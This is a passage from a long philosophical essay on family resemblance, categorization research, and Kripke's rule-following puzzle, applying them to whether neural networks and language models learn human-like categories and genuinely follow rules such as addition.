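Juul reports that Suits later wrote of Wittgenstein, "his look was fleeting, and he saw very little". But Suits's definition doesn't clearly fit some of Wittgenstein's own examples. The child with the ball may have no goal that a rule makes harder to reach. Juul used to say that ring-a-ring-a-roses isn't a game, because its outcome can't vary. After playing it with his small son, he noticed that falling down together is hard for children of two or three, and that the group sometimes fails. *On the Concept of a Game* (2011) argues that Suits's conditions are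 neither necessary nor sufficient.

If Suits simply rules out the child with the ball, he has drawn a boundary for a special purpose, which Wittgenstein said anyone may do. To refute Wittgenstein about games, Suits's definition would have to match what competent speakers call a game, including in cases Suits had not considered. If it did, "game" would be a poor example of a word without a definition, and speakers might have been relying on a criterion none of them had stated, though Wittgenstein could still be right about other words.

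### Wittgenstein and Polanyi on examples

Polanyi said that a pupil who learns a word from examples has to grasp what the examples have in common. Wittgenstein explicitly rejects this account for "game". He says that the pupil has to learn to use the examples in a certain way, not to find a common feature that the teacher was "unable to formulate". He also denies that giving examples is a second-best kind of explanation.

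Wittgenstein also considers whether we know exactly what a game is and just can't tell other people. He answers that "this is not ignorance", because nobody has drawn the boundaries we supposedly fail to describe. An engineer could have told Wilbur Wright's riders how they really turned left, but if Wittgenstein is right, nobody could tell speakers who can't define "game" where its boundaries lie.

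Wittgenstein thought that speakers know something about concepts like "game" that is hard to put into words. Topological Media Lab's *Aphorism 76-80* presents a later passage in which he compares knowing what a game is to knowing how a clarinet sounds. Someone can know how a clarinet sounds without being able to say it, whereas anyone who knows a mountain's height can surely state it.

Even without a definition, there may be facts about a speaker's use of a word that the speaker cannot report. One is how much each similarity counts. A person may confidently call patience a game and fortune-telling something else without being able to say how they weighed the cards against the purpose. An observer might be able to work this out from their choices, which would make it tacit knowledge of the kind Polanyi described. (Wittgenstein's separate argument about rules raises the further question of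 whether such a person is following a rule at all.)

### When does a resemblance count?

Family resemblance also seems to explain too much. The philosopher Robert Richman, whom Mandelbaum cites, complained that it may account for how a word spreads to new things but not for where it stops. Any two things are alike in some respect. Chess and filling in a tax return both have strict rules, and people usually do both sitting down. So the claim that overlapping similarities guide our use of words explains almost nothing until someone specifies which similarities matter and how much.

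The psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, found a way to measure this. They took 20 members of each of six categories, such as furniture and fruit, and had 400 students list the attributes of various items, with a minute and a half for each. An attribute's weight is the number of items in the category that have it, and an item's family-resemblance score is the sum of the weights of its attributes. Here is the calculation for five games and five invented attributes:

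| Game | Several players | One side beats another | Rule book | Cards | Running or dancing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 4 | 3 | 4 | – | 2 | 13 |
| Bridge | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | – | 13 |
| Chess | 4 | 3 | 4 | – | – | 11 |
| Patience | – | – | 4 | 2 | – | 6 |
| Ring-a-ring-a-roses | 4 | – | – | – | 2 | 6 |

Four of these games have several players, so that attribute adds 4 to the score of each of the four. No attribute belongs to all five games. Patience and ring-a-ring-a-roses share no attributes, but each has two in common with bridge or tennis.

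Other students had rated how well each item fitted their idea of its category. They rated a chair, for instance, as a very good example of furniture and a telephone as a poor one. The correlation between these ratings and the family-resemblance scores ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. Four of the categories had just one attribute that was true of all 20 items, and two had none. Even the shared attributes often didn't distinguish the category from others, just as being something you eat doesn't distinguish fruit from bread.

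When Rosch and Mervis described these results to people, they generally insisted that the members of a category must have many things in common, even when they could not name one without a counterexample. Rosch and Mervis's explanation was that people may think of the best examples when they hear a category's name, and those examples do have a lot in common. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, whereas the five least typical shared 2. For fruit, the numbers were 16 and 0.

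Rosch and Mervis also give a partial answer to Richman. They found that the most typical members of a category share the fewest attributes with members of rival categories. An attribute is therefore a good guide to membership only if it is common inside the category and rare outside it. Chess and tax returns both have strict rules, but so do many things that are not games, which makes this similarity weak evidence that a tax return is a game.

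High correlations do not show that a category lacks a definition. Rosch and Mervis expected the same pattern in categories whose members share defining features, and found correlations of 0.69 to 0.94 for pictures of everyday things such as lamps and cars, where the members of each category have many attributes in common. Their scores also leave out anything the students noticed but could not name. With real categories they could not tell what caused what, so they also invented categories of letter strings. People learned the strings with more family resemblance more easily, identified them faster, and rated them as more typical.

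### Prototypes and remembered examples

The score describes a category, but it does not say what people do when they decide whether something belongs to it. According to prototype models, people store a summary of each category, such as an average member, and compare new things with that. According to exemplar models, they remember individual members and compare new things with all of them. A common exemplar formula for choosing between two categories, A and B, is

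P(A) = *S*_A / (*S*_A + *S*_B)

where P(A) is the probability of choosing A, *S*_A is the new item's total similarity to all the remembered members of A, and *S*_B is the same for B. A simple measure of similarity between two items starts at 1 and is multiplied by a fixed number, say 0.2, for every feature on which they differ. Items that differ on two features then have a similarity of 0.04.

*A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) describes an experiment in which these models give different answers. Sixteen people learned to sort 14 six-letter nonsense words into two categories. If each letter is written as 0 or 1, a set built to this design looks like this:

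| Category | Prototype | Ordinary members | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 000000 | 100000, 010000, 001000, 000100, 000010 | 111101 |
| B | 111111 | 011111, 101111, 110111, 111011, 111110 | 000001 |

The word 111101 belongs to A, but it differs from A's prototype in five letters and from B's in only one, so someone who compared it with the prototypes would put it in B.

Now suppose someone remembers all 14 words. The word 111101 has a similarity of 1 to itself, and the other members of A add about 0.007, so *S*_A is about 1.007. In B, the prototype adds 0.2, the five ordinary members add 0.04 each and the exception adds almost nothing, so *S*_B is about 0.402. The probability of choosing A is 1.007/1.409, or about 71%.

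If each difference multiplies similarity by 0.5 instead, the words are harder to tell apart and the probability of choosing A falls to 42%, so the exemplar model usually gets the exception wrong too. In the experiment, people's choices fitted prototype theory better early in training and exemplar theory better later.

The exemplar model shows how someone could have a concept without having any summary of it to report. To explain what a game is, they could only describe some games and add that similar things are games too, which is how Wittgenstein said we explain it.

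### How a network learns a category

A network trained on labelled photographs can also learn a category that nobody has defined. It might compute a score for "chair" from several cues, none of which has to be present in every picture. Suppose legs, a seat and a back each add 2 to the score, and anything scoring above 3 counts as a chair. A stool passes with legs and a seat, a floor chair with a seat and a back, and a broken chair with legs and a back. No feature is common to all three. A real network combines far more cues, most of which have no convenient name.

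Training also determines which resemblances count. A cue that appears equally often with every label does nothing to reduce the network's errors, so training does not push the network to give it much weight. A cue that separates chairs from tables is more useful. The labels thus play part of the role that rival categories play in Rosch and Mervis's account.

The activations that a picture produces form a list of numbers, called a vector. Researchers often compare vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, the cosine similarity of (3, 1) and (6, 2) is 1, and that of (3, 1) and (1, 3) is 0.6. Training tends to give pictures with the same label similar vectors, so closeness between vectors serves as a measure of resemblance. The average vector of many chairs can serve as a prototype.

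*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1977 argument that similarity cannot be a distance, because people's judgments of it depend on context and on which of two things they compare to the other. In 1986 Robert Nosofsky showed that distances can match these judgments very well if each dimension is weighted to suit the context. Plain cosine similarity has no such weights, so it may miss similarities that a network's vectors contain.

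### Do people and models have the same categories?

A network could label most photographs of cows correctly by looking for green fields, just as a model that reads X-rays might rely on a clinic's mark on the image. To detect this, researchers would have to separate the animal from its usual background, for instance by testing the network on a cow on a beach and on an empty field. If the answer depends on the background and not on the animal, the network has not learned what people mean by "cow".

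Even a network that responds to the animal in a picture might group animals differently from people. To test this, researchers show people three pictures and ask which is the odd one out. For the network, they pair the two pictures with the most similar vectors and count the third as its choice. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that larger networks were better at labelling pictures but did not consistently agree more with people about the odd one out. Agreement rose substantially when the researchers fitted a simple transformation of the vectors to human choices, and the improvement carried over to new pictures. So the networks seem to have had much of the relevant information but weighted it differently from people.

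*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) fine-tuned vision networks on human-like similarity judgments. On one set of pictures, the fine-tuned networks matched people's choices 66% to 69% of the time, although people agreed with one another only 62% of the time. A network can exceed human agreement because it can learn the most popular answer, while individual people often choose differently. Matching people's choices is good evidence of human-like similarity judgments, but it would not reveal whether a network relies on the background when background and object go together.

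*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models group items as people do, using ratings that Rosch and other psychologists collected in the 1970s. The researchers took vectors for 1,049 items from more than 40 models, grouped similar vectors automatically and compared the groups with 34 human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT, a small, older model, reached 0.60 and did as well as models a hundred times its size.

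The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close the vector for each item, such as "robin", is to the vector for its category, such as "bird", and compared this with people's ratings. For most models the correlation was below 0.2, whereas Rosch and Mervis got 0.84 or more using lists of attributes. Shani and colleagues concluded that the models capture the boundaries of categories but miss much of the structure inside them.

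That conclusion may be too strong. A model could contain the information that robins are typical birds without placing "robin" especially close to "bird", in which case an unweighted cosine would not detect that information. Shani and colleagues also needed access to the vectors, so they could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. A model's written output can suggest a different conclusion. *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-3, a language model from 2020, listed the features of objects. Its lists resembled people's and could predict people's judgments of similarity and category membership.

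Shani and colleagues also report that the models' groups balance compactness and detail better than human categories do. However, they measured compactness by how close together a group's items are in the models' vectors, and the method they used to form the groups minimises those distances, so the comparison put the human categories at a disadvantage.

*The One-Word Census* (2026) compared 105 language models with people who had named the first example of a category that came to mind. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories. Oak, for example, made up 95% of the models' answers in its category but only 31% of people's. This suggests that typical examples strongly influence what models write, even if cosines between vectors show little sign of it.

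If all 105 models had exactly the human probabilities but always gave their likeliest answer, they would all say "oak", so the concentration alone is not evidence of a different concept. Stronger evidence comes from the 14 categories with full human data, where the models' most popular answer matched people's in only five. Still, at least one person had given the same answer for 92% of the models' choices in those categories, so the models mostly named recognised members of the category but differed from people in which one they put first.

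## Following a rule and merely fitting one

Behaviour fits a rule if it matches what the rule describes, whatever produces it. Following a rule means acting as it requires because of the rule, so that a departure from it counts as a mistake. The planets fit the laws of motion but don't follow them, since a planet can't make a mistake in its orbit. Someone may also use the word "game" consistently all their life without following any rule.

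In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to write out number series when told to, and has practised with numbers up to 1000. When the teacher tells him to carry on adding 2 past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, but the pupil doesn't understand and says he went on in the same way. Wittgenstein suggests that the pupil may naturally understand the order as other people would understand "Add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000", much as someone might naturally respond to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.

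The teacher will say that he meant the pupil to write 1002, but he wasn't thinking of 1002 when he gave the order, and certainly not of 1868 after 1866. Wittgenstein grants that the teacher would have said "1002" if asked. This is like saying that you would have jumped in if someone had fallen into the water. The claim about the teacher may well be true, but it doesn't mean his mind had already run through the series.

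Even if the teacher meant something general, such as "always write the next number but one", that is another instruction the pupil could interpret in his own way. If every instruction needs an interpretation, every interpretation needs another. Anything the pupil writes agrees with the order on some interpretation and conflicts with it on another, so it no longer makes sense to speak of agreement or conflict.

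Ryle and Polanyi also used regresses of this kind. Wittgenstein thought this one rests on a misunderstanding, and that there must be "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". People show this grasp in what they call obeying the rule and going against it. A walker follows a signpost because of training, but only where people have a custom of using signposts. Thinking you are obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it, so the pupil's confidence can't settle whether he is obeying it. If someone keeps asking for reasons, the teacher will run out of them and can only say, "This is simply what I do."

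None of this requires the pupil to be able to state the rule. Wittgenstein mentions calculating prodigies who get the right answer but cannot say how, and asks whether we should deny that they calculate. His only reply is that there is a family of cases.

### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke turned the paradox into a puzzle about addition in a book of 1982. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets it out in detail. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A sceptic then tells you that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, called quus:

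*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5 otherwise

Saul Kripke imagines a sceptic talking to someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. The sceptic defines "quus" as a function that gives the same answer as plus when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum the person has done therefore fits quus as well as plus. When the person is asked for 68 plus 57, the sceptic argues that they should answer 5 if they want to use the word "plus" as they always have.

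Kripke calls this suggestion crazy, but he thinks that if it is false, some fact about you must make it false. He does not doubt that 68 and 57 add up to 125, or that you remember your past correctly. You may look through everything you have ever done or thought. The fact you are looking for has to settle that you meant plus, and it has to show why 125 is the answer you *should* give. (If you have added larger numbers, the sceptic can choose a larger limit.)

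You might reply that you learned to add by counting, for example by pushing two heaps of marbles together and counting them all. The sceptic answers that by "count" you meant "quount", which matches counting only for small heaps. The puzzle also applies beyond arithmetic. *Rule-Following II* (Reiland, 2024) quotes Kripke's invented word "tabair", which covers chairs at the base of the Eiffel Tower and tables everywhere else. If you have never seen furniture at the base of the Eiffel Tower, your past use of "table" fits both meanings.

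### What you would have said

One popular answer is that you meant plus because you were disposed to give sums. You would have said 125 if asked, just as a fragile glass would break if dropped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) discusses Kripke's three objections to this answer and the replies to them.

First, a person's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. If quus differs from plus only for those numbers, her dispositions fit both functions. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri too, even though it would decay before anyone could get it there. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could break there without being a different kind of thing, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. She would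 also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with a brain like that, but this does not show that she has the potential to be world champion.

Second, people can be disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, so he says that 19 + 19 is 28. We want to say that Smith means plus and gets the sum wrong, but if his dispositions settle what he means, he means some other function and his answer is correct. Jared Warren has proposed counting only the answers people reliably give in normal situations, when they are not drunk or exhausted. That would deal with occasional slips. But a person who meant a quus-like function and reliably gave sums would be making mistakes in normal situations too. Warren has to rule out this possibility without assuming that she means plus, which is what he set out to explain.

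Kripke's third objection is that a disposition concerns what you *would* say, whereas meaning plus by a word concerns what you *should* say. Some philosophers deny that meaning a word in a certain way obliges you to do anything, but most accept that a meaningful word can be used correctly or incorrectly. The objection about Smith depends only on this second claim.

David Lewis accepted the naive answer that you are adding, not quadding. Adding means continuing in the same way when the numbers get big, quadding means doing something different, and nothing in you corresponds to that switch. His answer requires some ways of continuing to be objectively more alike than others. Boghossian can see no notion of likeness that would cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Lewis's answer is still useful for machines, because engineers can look inside one for a part that makes the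 switch.

### Kripke on machines

Kripke argued that a machine is no easier a case than a person, even though an engineer can open it up and see how it adds. He made the argument in a long footnote to his book and in lectures in 1984, which *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) explains from a transcript. He was arguing against functionalism, the view that states of mind are like the states of a program, which could run on a brain or on a computer.

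A program that adds two numbers digit by digit, from right to left, has to keep track only of whether it is carrying a one, so a fixed amount of memory is enough for numbers of any length. But a program is abstract, and any machine that runs it will sometimes go wrong and eventually break down. Wittgenstein drew a similar contrast. When we use a drawing of a machine to show how its parts move, we ignore the possibility that they might bend or melt, but we consider it when we predict what an actual machine will do.

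Kripke's central point is that a machine malfunctions only relative to a program. Saying that a machine adds because it would give the sum if it didn't malfunction therefore assumes that its program is addition. A jammed gear that makes the machine print 5 instead of 125 is a fault in an adding machine, but it could be a working part of a quadding machine. A physical description of the gear doesn't settle which kind of machine it is in. We usually know what the designers intended, but we wouldn't if the machine had fallen from the sky.

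Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, adds that asking the programmer only confirms that we could not have found the answer in the machine itself. Several readers of Feser's blog post objected that anyone who understood the circuits could see what they did. Another reader, a computer scientist, pointed out that all computers quadd in their basic operations, because each has a largest number it can handle. On a chip that stores whole numbers in 32 binary digits, for example, adding 1 to 4,294,967,295 can give 0. The chip's makers expect this, and some programs rely on it, but a bank that lost a deposit this way would call it an error. The circuit is the same in both cases, so examining it will not show whether the 0 is a mistake.

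### Community and custom

Kripke concluded that no fact about you answers the sceptic. On Wittgenstein's behalf, he proposed that people are entitled to say someone means plus if that person's answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in easy cases, and the person's mistakes are rarely bizarre. This practice is useful because someone who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts the way other people do. It also gives others a basis for correcting the pupil who writes 1004, even though nothing in his mind settles what he meant.

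A community, like a lone speaker, has done only finitely many sums. Wright (1984) concluded that a community does no better than a lone speaker at supplying an objective standard. Kripke can accept this, since he had given up looking for a fact that determines what anyone means. But saying that someone means addition by "plus" also follows a rule, and the sceptic can ask what determines how to apply that rule.

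John McDowell thinks Kripke accepted a paradox that Wittgenstein wanted to get rid of. The sceptic can always produce another interpretation, but this matters only if understanding an order consists in interpreting it. A pupil who has been trained in the custom of adding writes 1002 after 1000 without first choosing among readings of "+2". Baker and Hacker, in *Wittgenstein*, a commentary on these passages, likewise deny that anything has to connect a rule with its correct applications, since someone who doesn't see that 1002 comes after 1000 has not yet understood "add 2".

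In an earlier book, *Language, Sense and Nonsense* (1984), Baker and Hacker attacked the idea that speakers follow hidden rules that only linguists can discover. They held that people who follow a rule must be able to use it to explain, justify or correct what they do, though they may do this by giving examples. On this view, the children in Berko's study were not following the linguist's rule for plurals, even when they conformed to it.

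Even if understanding isn't interpreting, something must make it true that the pupil learned to add 2 and not the odd rule that changes at 1000. McDowell thinks we can explain this only by using notions such as rule and custom again. That may be acceptable when we talk about one another, since we already share many customs, but it helps us little with an unfamiliar machine.

Hannah Ginsborg proposes a middle case between following a rule and merely fitting one. A child who writes 1002 is disposed to write it and also takes it to be appropriate, without having any rule in mind. Reiland explains that this attitude is meant to distinguish people from automata. It would give Berko's children a standard of their own, since a child can feel that *wugs* is right without knowing why.

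### Sellars and Brandom

The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars noticed that a child could not learn a first language by obeying its rules, because the child would need a language to understand them. In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), he described pattern-governed behaviour, which lies between obeying a rule and happening to conform to one. For example, a honeybee that has found food does a dance that directs other bees to it. The bee has no idea of the pattern as a whole, but its steps do not fit together by accident. It makes them because dances with that pattern helped earlier bees survive.

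Parents can shape a child's speech in a similar way, by encouraging some responses and correcting others. Sellars later distinguished rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how something ought to be. For example, a clock ought to chime on the hour. The clock can't obey this rule, but its owner can act on it by repairing the clock. Parents likewise act to make the child's speech what it ought to be. The child becomes a full rule-follower later, once they can criticise speech and teach others.

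Robert Brandom, who built on Sellars's work, presented the problem as a dilemma in *Making It Explicit* (1994). If rules are written or spoken commands, people need more rules to apply them, and the regress starts. If rules are merely regularities in behaviour, nobody can break one, because any finite stretch of behaviour fits some regularity. The pupil's series, for example, fits the odd rule.

Brandom's solution is that norms exist in practice before anybody states them, because people treat what others do as correct or incorrect. Someone who makes a claim commits to what follows from it, and other people keep track of these commitments and of whether the speaker is entitled to them. A parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things is not making a claim in this sense, because it does not commit to the thing being coloured.

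The sceptic can object to Brandom too. If treating an answer as incorrect just means frowning at it, a community's frowns are another regularity that fits more than one rule. Brandom replies that people can also frown when they shouldn't, so his account relies on norms at every level and does not try to explain them in non-normative terms.

### Standards from history

Ruth Millikan looked for the standard in biological history. Her example, in a 1990 article, is the male hoverfly, which chases passing females. He turns through an angle that depends on how fast a female's image crosses his retina, and if all goes well he intercepts her. Millikan rejects the sceptical suggestion that the fly's real rule might have an exception for some narrow range of speeds that no hoverfly has ever met. She argues that such an exception did nothing to help the fly's ancestors find mates, so it plays no part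 in explaining why he has this mechanism. His ancestors' successes set the standard for a correct turn, so he can follow an unstated rule, or fail to, without belonging to a community.

Feser, following the philosopher Jeff Buechner, objects that for any program natural selection might have given us, another would have had equal survival value. A rule with an exception for cases no ancestor met would have served the ancestors as well as the same rule without it. Millikan has to reply that the rule without the exception explains their success better, which brings back Lewis's idea that some ways of going on are simpler than others. Burgess objects, more basically, that a Darwinian can say that the heart pumps blood but not that it is *for* pumping blood, because evolution has no intentions. For Millikan, saying that the heart is for pumping blood just means that hearts exist because earlier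 ones pumped it.

Reiland mentions a related view of Tyler Burge's, that our minds represent bodies and not some quus-like alternative because evolution selected them to do so. Reiland thinks Kripke's demand that a rule guide its follower doesn't apply to this view, because the demand concerns things people do intentionally, like using words, and much of what the mind does is automatic. But Reiland thinks that without guidance, the question becomes what a state represents rather than which rule somebody follows.

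### A network trained to add

Suppose engineers train a small network on all 3,249 sums of two numbers from 0 to 56, until it gets every one right. They then ask it for 68 + 57, and it outputs 5. By the engineers' standard the output is wrong. But it may not be wrong by any standard that belongs to the network, and on this the accounts disagree:

| Account | Is 5 the network's own mistake? | Must a rule-follower be able to state the rule? |
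|---|---|---|
| Simple dispositions | No, because 5 is what it is disposed to give | No |
| Kripke's community | Only if people accept it as one who means plus | No |
| McDowell | Only if it shares in the custom of adding | No |
| Baker and Hacker | Only if it can use the rule to justify and correct answers | At least by giving examples |
| Ginsborg | Only if it can take an answer to be appropriate | No |
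| Sellars | Yes, in the way that a clock can be wrong | No |
| Brandom | Only if it can take on commitments | No |
| Function | Yes, if its training gave it the function of adding | No |

Most of these accounts allow someone to follow a rule without being able to state it. If they deny that the network follows a rule, it is because the network lacks something else, such as a place in a community or a sense of what is appropriate.

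The training objective doesn't supply the standard, even though training scores each output against a right answer, because plus and quus give the same answer for every pair in this training set. Whatever the network's weights are, its loss is therefore the same measured against either function. The engineers may say that their objective was to teach it to add numbers of any size, but that describes what they wanted rather than what the training measured. Adding larger numbers to the training set leaves the same problem, since some other function will match plus on those numbers and differ from it on still larger ones.

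Many training methods favour simple solutions, which may make 125 a more likely output than 5. That helps us predict the output, but it doesn't make it correct. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) make a similar point when they apply Kripke's argument to language models. A model may have learned the probabilities in its training data very well, but the sceptic can ask what justifies assuming that they hold elsewhere.

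The accounts also differ over errors in the training data. Suppose the training set covers addition of numbers up to 99, but someone has entered 115 as the answer to 68 + 57, and the network learns to give 115. That answer is scored as correct in training. On Sellars's view, the output ought to be 125, and the trainers should have brought that about but didn't. The functional account can support either verdict. The weights that produce 115 survived because they reduced the loss, which makes 115 a success. But Millikan also holds that tools can get their functions from their makers' intentions, and the makers wanted correct sums, which makes 115 a failure.

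The same problem is larger in a language model. In pretraining, the right answer is whatever came next in the text, even if it was a wrong sum. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy", the inference that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else. Fine-tuning gives it other objectives, and it can acquire abilities, such as solving mathematical problems, that nobody specifically trained it for. They are right, but this makes the pretraining objective a poor standard for those abilities, because a model that adds correctly will sometimes be worse at predicting web pages with wrong sums than one that doesn't.

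### Looking inside

If the engineers examine the network, they might find that it works through the digits and carries ones. That would be much better evidence that it has the rule for addition than if it had memorised 3,249 answers. They might also find that it outputs 5 because some activation reached its limit halfway through the calculation. Or they might find a part that detects numbers above 56 and switches the output to 5, in which case they have a quadding machine. (The methods that researchers have found in real networks are often odder.)

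This is a testable version of Lewis's answer, and it rules out many of the sceptic's suggestions, but not all. If an activation reaches its limit, the engineers will call this a breakdown, but Kripke would point out that it is a breakdown only if the network is for adding. The engineers can learn from the mechanism which procedure the network carries out, but they still need a reason to call a departure from addition a fault.

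The blog post *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* compares this kind of inspection with the way teachers ask children to show their working. A child who uses the right method has learned to multiply, even if they make a few mistakes. A language model's written working is weaker evidence, since it may be no more accurate than the model's other explanations of itself. This also matters for Baker and Hacker's condition, because a chatbot can recite the rule for carrying and cite it to justify an answer without having used it.

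Barman and colleagues tested models on additions longer than those in their training. The models were almost always right at the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed beyond them. Of the six remedies from earlier research that they examined, many extended the range, some by a lot, but none removed the collapse. They argue that a system with the rule should get worse only gradually, as it runs short of memory or precision. The collapse is good evidence that these models had not learned a general procedure for adding. However, Barman and colleagues are wrong to say that Kripke's plus/quus problem predicts it. The problem implies nothing about accuracy, and it would arise equally for a network that never got a sum wrong.

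### People as the standard

If neither training nor mechanism is enough, the standard may have to come from people. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws on Wittgenstein and Brandom to argue that it always does. People decide whether a language model's output is correct and answer for what happens when they rely on it. The model takes on no commitments, so a mistake is never its own. Fenoglio holds that greater ability would not change this, even if the model could describe its own tendencies accurately, because it lacks a position among people who hold one another to account. On this view, no test of behaviour could show that a model follows rules, though Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might give AI systems such a position.

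If Fenoglio is right, a change in how people treat a network could help make it a rule-follower without any change to its weights. That may be the right view of responsibility, but it is less helpful for telling whether a network has learned to add or to quadd, because a network that adds and one that quadds would have the same position.

People may also disagree about the standard. In *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, Buechner (2018) extends Kripke's argument from minds to ordinary computers. In a note, he asks which users get to stipulate what a machine is computing, but leaves the question open. The bank and the programmer who relies on the chip's return to 0 would stipulate different things.

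Barman and colleagues see another difference between people and models, which is that other people keep correcting a speaker, whereas a model under test is only scored against a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgements. Outside tests, though, users also correct chatbots. If a user says that a sum is wrong, the model may withdraw its answer and redo the sum, and developers can train later models on such exchanges. This is closer to what happens to Wittgenstein's pupil. The model would give better evidence of following a rule if it also kept its answer when the user was wrong, because a model that gives up right answers as readily as wrong ones is responding to the objection rather than the rule.

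*Machines of Meaning* (2024) argues that rules do not produce people's behaviour either. On this view, rules are models of consistencies that we observe in behaviour, and speakers come to resemble one another by interacting. This would make people and networks more alike, since a rule could describe what either does without having produced it. But Brandom's objection to mere regularities applies here too. The pupil who wrote 1004 was consistent, so consistency alone cannot explain why his answer was a mistake.

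## Tacit knowledge as an internal cause of behaviour

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language, and that this knowledge guides what they say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* contrasts such knowledge with the ordinary kind through the example of Ruth, an English speaker. Asked for the largest city in Illinois, Ruth will say Chicago. But she cannot explain how the meanings of English words combine into the meanings of sentences, even though she regularly understands new sentences.

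The philosopher W. V. Quine objected in 1970 that different sets of rules can fit exactly the same behaviour. For the English plural, for example, one set of rules lists the three endings and where each belongs. Another set adds a *z* sound to every noun, puts a vowel before it if the noun ends in a hissing or buzzing sound, and changes it to an *s* after other voiceless consonants. Both sets give *glasses*, *cats* and *dogs*, as well as *wugs* for the invented noun *wug*.

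For Quine, a rule guides people's behaviour only if they know the rule and can state it. Danish schoolchildren who had learned the rules of English could be guided by them. The behaviour of native speakers who cannot state any rules only fits those rules, and it fits equally well any other set that allows the same sentences. Chomsky wanted something between fitting a rule and being guided by it, and Quine asked what could make one of two grammars that allow the same sentences the speaker's own. Unlike plus and quus, which give different answers to some sums, the two grammars agree about every sentence, so nothing a speaker says or accepts could decide between them.

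### Ten names and ten predicates

The philosopher Gareth Evans responded to the challenge in a 1981 paper. He imagined a language with ten names, *a* to *j*, and ten predicates, *F* to *O*. The name *a* stands for John and *b* for Harry, while *F* means bald and *G* means happy. Every sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are 100 sentences. For example, *Fa* means that John is bald.

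A theory of meaning for this language derives the meaning of each sentence from basic statements called axioms. One theory has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. Another has 21: ten for the names, ten for the predicates, and one for combining a name with a predicate. The two theories give every sentence the same meaning, so they are a small example of Quine's problem.

The philosopher Crispin Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, distinguished two ways of connecting such a theory with a speaker. Speakers might implicitly believe the axioms, or the axioms might describe speakers' dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean. Evans chose the second option. In his view, someone who tacitly knows the theory with 21 axioms has a separate disposition for each word, and something inside the person explains each one. Someone who tacitly knows the longer theory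 has 100 unrelated dispositions.

These two speakers would understand the same sentences, but they would learn, forget and correct them differently:

| What happens | 100 separate causes | A cause for each word |
|---|---|---|
| A learner masters the ten sentences about John and the ten about baldness | The learner understands those 19 sentences (*Fa* is in both groups) | The learner understands all 100 |
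| An injury destroys one cause | The speaker loses one sentence | The speaker loses the ten sentences that contain one word |
| Someone explains that *Fa* really means that John is thin, because *F* means thin | The speaker changes one sentence | The speaker changes all ten sentences with *F* |

Berko's children passed a test like the one in the first row when they said *wugs*. Both sets of plural rules apply to new words, so passing does not show which set the children had. A psychologist would need other kinds of evidence to find out, such as which plurals a brain injury disrupts together.

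*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a post on Thornton's blog, describes how later philosophers tried to make Evans's tests more exact. The language also has a theory with only 20 axioms, which needs no separate axiom about combining words because each predicate's axiom already covers what it means when joined to any name. Martin Davies asked in the title of a 1987 article whether a five per cent difference could matter, and he showed that it could by considering how speakers would revise their use of the language. If everyone started using these sentences to talk about the past, so that *Fa* now meant that John was bald, a speaker with 21 causes would need to change only the one for combining words. A speaker with 20 would have to change the ten predicates separately, and might for a while use *F* in the new way but *G* in the old way.

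### The memory that needed feeding

Davies used another imaginary speaker to show that patterns of loss can mislead. This speaker stores all 100 meanings separately, in a memory with ten rows for the names and ten columns for the predicates. Each cell needs two nutrients to survive, say one for its row and one for its column. If the nutrient for John's row runs out, the speaker stops understanding all ten sentences about John. This looks just like losing a single item of information about the name, but the speaker never had one.

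Davies concluded that the common cause must be sensitive to the information stored. The nutrients don't meet this condition, because they keep a cell alive whatever information it holds. Correcting the meaning in one cell would therefore show that this speaker lacks such a cause, since the other nine cells in its column would stay the same.

The post on Thornton's blog doubts that this solves the problem, because someone could perhaps invent plumbing for corrections too, and because Davies had no full account of what makes a process a matter of information rather than mere cause and effect. The complaint is fair, but the new plumbing would be a weaker counterexample than the nutrients. A pipe that carried every correction about *F* to all ten sentences with *F* would do much of what a stored meaning for *F* is supposed to do.

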